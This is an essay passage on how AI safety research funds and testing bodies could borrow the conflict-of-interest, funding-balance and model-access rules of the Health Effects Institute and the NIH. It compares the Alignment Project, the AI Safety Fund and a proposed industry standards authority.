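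AI safety could use the same procedure when a developer disputes a damaging test result. A reanalysis team would need the test logs, the scoring instructions and the exact version of the model. The team couldn't rerun the test if the developer had deleted that version, whereas Krewski's team could still reread death certificates from years earlier. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, but this doesn't give outsiders a right to use them. A partnership could require developers to keep each tested version available for reanalysis for a set number of years.

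### Why carmakers pay, and what the institute can't do

Carmakers had reasons to pay that most AI developers lack. In 1977 Congress banned emission-control devices that create an unreasonable risk to public health, so manufacturers needed to know what their technology did to people. The EPA was also going to limit emissions whether or not they cooperated. Paying for half of the research gave them a say in its topics and some assurance that the EPA would not rely only on its own scientists.

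The institute also studies a hazard that the whole industry shares. If it finds that diesel exhaust causes asthma, Ford does not lose customers to Toyota. A test of an AI model usually covers one named model, so a bad result harms its developer and may benefit rivals.

Investigating a single company took a different kind of organisation. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit supported largely by foundations, helped expose Volkswagen for selling diesel cars with software that fully switched on the emission controls only during official tests. It paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure exhaust on the road. Of the three cars they tested, the two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The researchers could get the cars without Volkswagen's help, but few AI safety researchers can test a closed model without its developer's knowledge,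 so this kind of investigation is harder to repeat in AI.

Carmakers had also tried paying for health research without a public partner. Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW funded a German research group that in 2014 commissioned a laboratory in New Mexico to expose ten monkeys to diesel exhaust, hoping to show that modern engines were cleaner. The laboratory did not know that the test car, a Volkswagen, had the cheating software. The companies closed the group in 2017. Volkswagen also sponsors the Health Effects Institute, so the two bodies differ in their rules rather than in who paid.

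Sceptics have had some reason to question the institute's record. In 1999 one of its expert panels concluded that existing studies of railway workers were too weak to be used to calculate how much lung cancer diesel exhaust causes, which suited the engine makers who were helping to pay for the institute. In 2015 another panel judged that newer studies of truck drivers and miners could support such a calculation, a finding much less favourable to the engine makers. The second decision suggests that the first reflected the quality of the data, but it came only after sixteen years.

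Balanced funding also ties the institute to the federal budget. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* lists the EPA's Office of Research and Development first among the agency offices that support the institute. The EPA began closing that office in September 2025. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026), the agency moved the office's scientists elsewhere and gave some of its work to a new office supervised by political appointees.

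The Health Effects Institute still listed the EPA among its sponsors in its annual report for 2025, alongside more than a dozen vehicle and engine makers. The list doesn't show how much each sponsor paid. The Trump administration had proposed cutting the EPA's overall budget by 55%, and the House had proposed a 23% cut, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Funding Salvaged in US Congress Spending Bill*. The final cut was nearly 4%, or $320 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 Interior Environment and Related Agencies Minibus Summary*.

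A strict balancing rule would double the effect of any cut. Suppose a government and an industry each give $5 million a year, and the government cuts its contribution to $2 million. To stay balanced, the fund must turn away $3 million from industry, so its budget falls from $10 million to $4 million. If it keeps the industry money, companies will pay more than 70% of its costs, not far below the alcohol companies' share of the drinking trial. Philanthropies could fill part of the gap, as they do in the institute's separately funded programme on global air pollution.

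### What the NIH changed after the alcohol trial

The NIH stopped a trial of moderate drinking in which officials had courted alcohol companies before the firewall was in place. It then kept the Foundation for the NIH as the intermediary and set new conflict-of-interest rules for its own staff. NIH (2018) describes a longer form for officials who want the foundation to raise private money. They must state whether they have emailed, phoned or met possible donors, and whether they discussed scientific goals, data or funding.

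The NIH also wanted outside advisers to discuss every planned funding call at a public meeting. The alcohol institute had skipped that step, and two or three scientists who later led the trial had commented on the call as officials wrote it. Under the new principles, outside scientists should not help write a call. If a workshop influences a call, the NIH should publish the participant list, the slides and a summary within six weeks of the workshop or at least 30 days before the call appears.

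The NIH should make the final decisions on design and data analysis in trials it funds with companies. This rule would have given little protection in the alcohol trial, because the officials applying it were among those who wanted the companies' money. The NIH found nothing wrong with the foundation's written agreement for that trial, but officials had undermined the firewall before it took effect. The Health Effects Institute has a better arrangement, since its committees have no sponsor to please when they choose and review studies.

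The NIH planned a central record of partnerships that its institutes turn down for non-scientific reasons, such as a donor's reputation. Otherwise a company that one institute refused could quietly approach another. AI safety funders could use such a record because they share many donors. If the Alignment Project refused a developer's money because of the conditions attached to it, the developer could offer it to another fund that did not know about the refusal. But AI funders would have to share this information between separate organisations in several countries, whereas the NIH only has to share it among its own 27 institutes and centres.

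Publishing a dated list of the AI Security Institute's early meetings with the Alignment Project's founding company backers, including the topics discussed, would also help outsiders judge whether those companies influenced the call. Public discussion of a draft call would add perhaps a month to a programme that took about five months to choose its projects. Funders could skip that discussion for an urgent call if they published the draft and any comments from companies.

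The NIH tells its staff not to give any applicant an advantage by guiding the scientific content of a proposal, a principle that fits the Alignment Project less well. The AI Security Institute's staff helped every shortlisted team improve its proposal, and those who helped could not sit on the final panel. This seems a reasonable alternative in a new field, where good researchers may never have written an alignment proposal.

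### The Alignment Project against the NIH's ten criteria

The NIH also drafted ten criteria for approving a partnership. Its science policy office and a steering committee each score every criterion zero or one. The table applies these criteria to what the Alignment Project's funders have made public.

| NIH criterion | Alignment Project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the agency's mission | Alignment is part of the Institute's work | Pass |
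| Director confirms that it is a priority and that staff approached partners properly | Outsiders can't see how staff approached the founding backers | Unclear |
| No partner's mission conflicts with the agency's or government's | Developers say they want safe AI | Pass |
| Avoids duplication or meets an unmet need | Pays for theory that companies neglect | Pass |
| Has milestones and a timeline | Each grant does, but the planned second round did not open | Partial |
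| Defines expected outcomes and benefits | Clear for some tools, not for theory | Fail |
| Budget separates agency and partner contributions | Only OpenAI's share is public | Fail |
| Combines resources from several sectors | Cash, computing and expert support | Pass |
| Has no conflicts of interest, or manages them adequately | Funders may score applications | Fail |
| Is transparent where possible | Publishes its rules, advisers and projects | Pass |

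The Alignment Project fails the NIH's criterion on outcomes because the criterion doesn't suit this kind of research. The NIH wrote it for partnerships that can often say in advance what a study will measure, and nobody can do this for a project on the theory of incentives for AI systems. The Alignment Project could meet a looser version by stating which question each grant addresses and what would persuade the researchers to abandon their approach.

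The project is responsible for not disclosing contributions, and could fix this in an afternoon by publishing each backer's cash and in-kind support and how it valued the in-kind support. The Institute presumably has these figures, so it might satisfy the NIH's reviewers, who would see the budget privately. But applicants and readers can't tell how much the programme depends on companies.

The conflict of interest is harder to excuse, because a developer may score proposals that could produce awkward findings about its own models. The simplest remedy is to let companies comment on whether a project is technically feasible, publish those comments after the awards, and leave the scoring to people with no ties to the companies. A company would then have less influence over where its money went and might give less. The Institute could afford that loss, at least for the cheaper projects.

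The result on milestones is partial, mostly because the programme's future is uncertain. The project does follow its grants closely. A government institute can't guarantee money that ministers haven't yet approved, but it can wait until it has the funds before announcing a season for a second round.

The criteria also have a flaw, because the NIH counts each one equally. The alcohol trial fitted the NIH's research mission, addressed an unanswered question, and had a timetable, defined outcomes and a clear budget. It might have scored six or seven out of ten despite its conflict of interest, about the same as the Alignment Project. A sponsor with a stake in the result is a more serious problem than a missing website, but each lowers the score by one point. An AI partnership that borrowed the list should make the conflict-of-interest criterion a condition of approval.

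### How the AI funds compare

None of the AI partnerships has rules close to the Health Effects Institute's. In the table, "not stated" means the Frontier Model Forum's page on the AI Safety Fund does not cover that point.

| Health Effects Institute rule | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund | Multi-agent call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced public and industry money | Public and company money, most shares unpublished | No public money | Public, company and charitable money |
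| Run by a board with no sponsor ties | No, run by a government institute that is also a funder | No, run by the company donors' association | No, a funder runs operations |
| Sponsors can't choose studies | No, they may score applications | Not stated | No, they consider applications jointly |
| A separate committee reviews finished work | No, the Institute checks final reports | Not stated | No finished projects yet |
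| All results and data made public | Depends on funder and project | Not stated | Funders may add conditions |
| Five-year renewals | A similar programme in 2026 is unlikely | Two rounds, with the rest kept for narrow projects | One call, with grants of one to two years |

Several of these gaps would be cheap to close. A fund can require grantees to publish all results, with a short delay if a finding would help criminals, and require every funder to accept the same terms. It can also pay a few outside researchers to review finished studies and publish their commentaries. Setting aside 2% of the Alignment Project's £27 million would provide £540,000, an average of £9,000 for each of its 60 projects. That would pay for a careful reading of each report but not for repeating many experiments, so reviewers would have to choose a few results to check in full.

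A ban on taking policy positions would require no resources, but it suits an organisation that only funds research. The AI Security Institute is part of a government department and the Frontier Model Forum is an industry body, so both have reasons unrelated to their grants to speak about policy.

The AI Safety Fund lost its only outside manager because the Meridian Institute, a non-profit, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, took over. Researchers had applied to the fund's second round that January, when Meridian was still the manager. By the time the fund announced the grants in December, it was managed by the association of the companies whose models some of those researchers would study.

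Nothing suggests that the Forum used its new position to protect its members, and it kept the fund going when it might otherwise have had to return the money or leave applicants waiting. But the fund's independence had depended on a contractor that could go out of business. The Health Effects Institute is less fragile because it is a separate corporation with its own board and charter, so its rules stay in place if a manager leaves.

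A smaller fund that can't justify its own corporation could name a successor in advance. Its founding agreement could require that if the manager closes, the money passes to another organisation with no company members, and that applications already under review keep the same judges. If no such organisation will take over, the fund could finish paying its existing grants and then close. The donors would need to agree to this at the start, before they know which applications might trouble them.

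### An industry standards body, and a charity for NIST

Developers are planning a larger organisation of their own. Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led body that would examine frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. FINRA is the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. In September, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed work on such a body.

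Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to set up the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), its rules would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the accreditation of independent auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

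*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that, as of September, the working group had not decided who could join, whether the planned body would run tests itself or how it would divide testing with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The group expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first assessments. Some people in the industry feared that the new standards would become a barrier to competitors.

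The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. The law requires most American brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. The AI companies have yet to say what powers their body would have, and no public agency would supervise it. If the body decided which tests count, it would also affect which safety research developers have a reason to use. Researchers who found a test that was better but more embarrassing to the companies would then need the companies' association to adopt it. The companies could reduce this problem by having the tests chosen by a committee whose members have no ties to them, much like the research committee at the Health Effects Institute.

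A charity attached to a public agency is another option. The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act, introduced in Congress in 2024, proposed a non-profit foundation for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. The foundation would support NIST as the Foundation for the NIH supports medical research, including by raising private money. Congress did not pass the bill that year.

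Such a foundation could hire specialists faster than a federal agency and let several donors pay for work on measurement and testing. It would also let developers help pay for the agency that evaluates their models. The drinking trial showed the risk of this arrangement, because money passed through a respectable charity while officials and donors dealt with each other directly. Congress could copy the NIH's disclosure form into the foundation's founding law and cap developers' share of the funding for any programme that tests their products.

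### A public funder that can match the companies

Balanced funding works only if the public side has enough money. Britain could afford the cash, given the extra £120 million promised to the AI Security Institute. In-kind support is harder to match. At the AI Biosecurity Lab, the developers' support is valued at up to twice the government's contribution. A partnership could count cash and in-kind support separately, balance only the cash, and give in-kind donors no votes in return for the access they provide.

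Even equal funding gives little protection if both funders want the same result. The EPA and the carmakers could watch each other because their interests conflicted. In the alcohol trial, officials and companies both wanted the study to go ahead, so neither had much reason to check the other. Britain's AI Security Institute has published harsh findings about a developer, but the British government has also signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to encourage their investment and the use of their AI in public services. The public partner in a fund that tests models should therefore be the part of government responsible for safety, with a budget that the departments seeking investment can't cut.

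The EPA's closure of its research office is a reason to involve more than one government. The Alignment Project already has Canadian and Australian public backers. If four governments each supplied a quarter of the public money and one left, a balanced fund would lose 25% of its budget rather than all of its public money.

### Access that a developer can't withdraw

The Health Effects Institute's researchers can buy a car or measure the air beside a road without the manufacturer's permission. AI safety researchers usually need the developer's permission to study its models, so even a fund with perfect rules on selection and publication could have nothing to study.

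Government testers also depend largely on agreements with developers. In May 2026 CAISI arranged to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The two sides can renegotiate again, and a developer that dislikes a result may then want narrower terms.

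A law would be more secure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two competing bills rely on independent organisations for the checks. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long. Only one Republican has backed the bill so far.

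None of these bills would automatically give a university team access, because the right they create is for government evaluators, not grantees. Congress could let the public agency share its access with approved researchers, under the same security rules as its own staff. Until then, a partnership can require access in its founding contract. Each developer would agree to provide a fixed version of its model for the length of a study, plus a few months for reanalysis, and could withdraw it only for a security reason that an outside expert had confirmed.

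### Reasons for companies to stay after a bad finding

Carmakers kept supporting the Health Effects Institute through decades of research on the harms of exhaust because the EPA would have regulated them anyway. AI developers face fewer penalties for withdrawing support. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House in early December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

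Legal duties would change developers' incentives. A developer that must pay for an audit in Illinois from 2028 has some reason to support shared research on audit methods, even if the research finds faults in its model, because it would otherwise have to meet the same duty with worse methods. Regulators could strengthen this incentive by accepting a jointly funded test as evidence of compliance, if the developer had stayed in the fund and had no say in the test's design.

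A fund can also remove the financial incentive to leave by having each company pay its full contribution into an independently managed account at the start. A company that instead pays £10 million in equal instalments over five years can respond to a damaging study at the end of the second year by withholding the remaining £6 million. Companies will resist paying early, and small ones may be unable to, but the sum is minor for a large developer. In exchange, the fund could offer advance notice of findings, so that the company has time to fix a flaw before publication.

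Testing every member's models at the same time would also help. A developer whose model does badly will be more willing to stay if its rivals have faced the same test and may do worse on the next one. This would bring AI safety research closer to the study of vehicle exhaust, where no carmaker is singled out. It would not work if the weakest developer never joined, so the fund should also test non-members' models wherever it can get access, and publish those results on the same day as the members' results.
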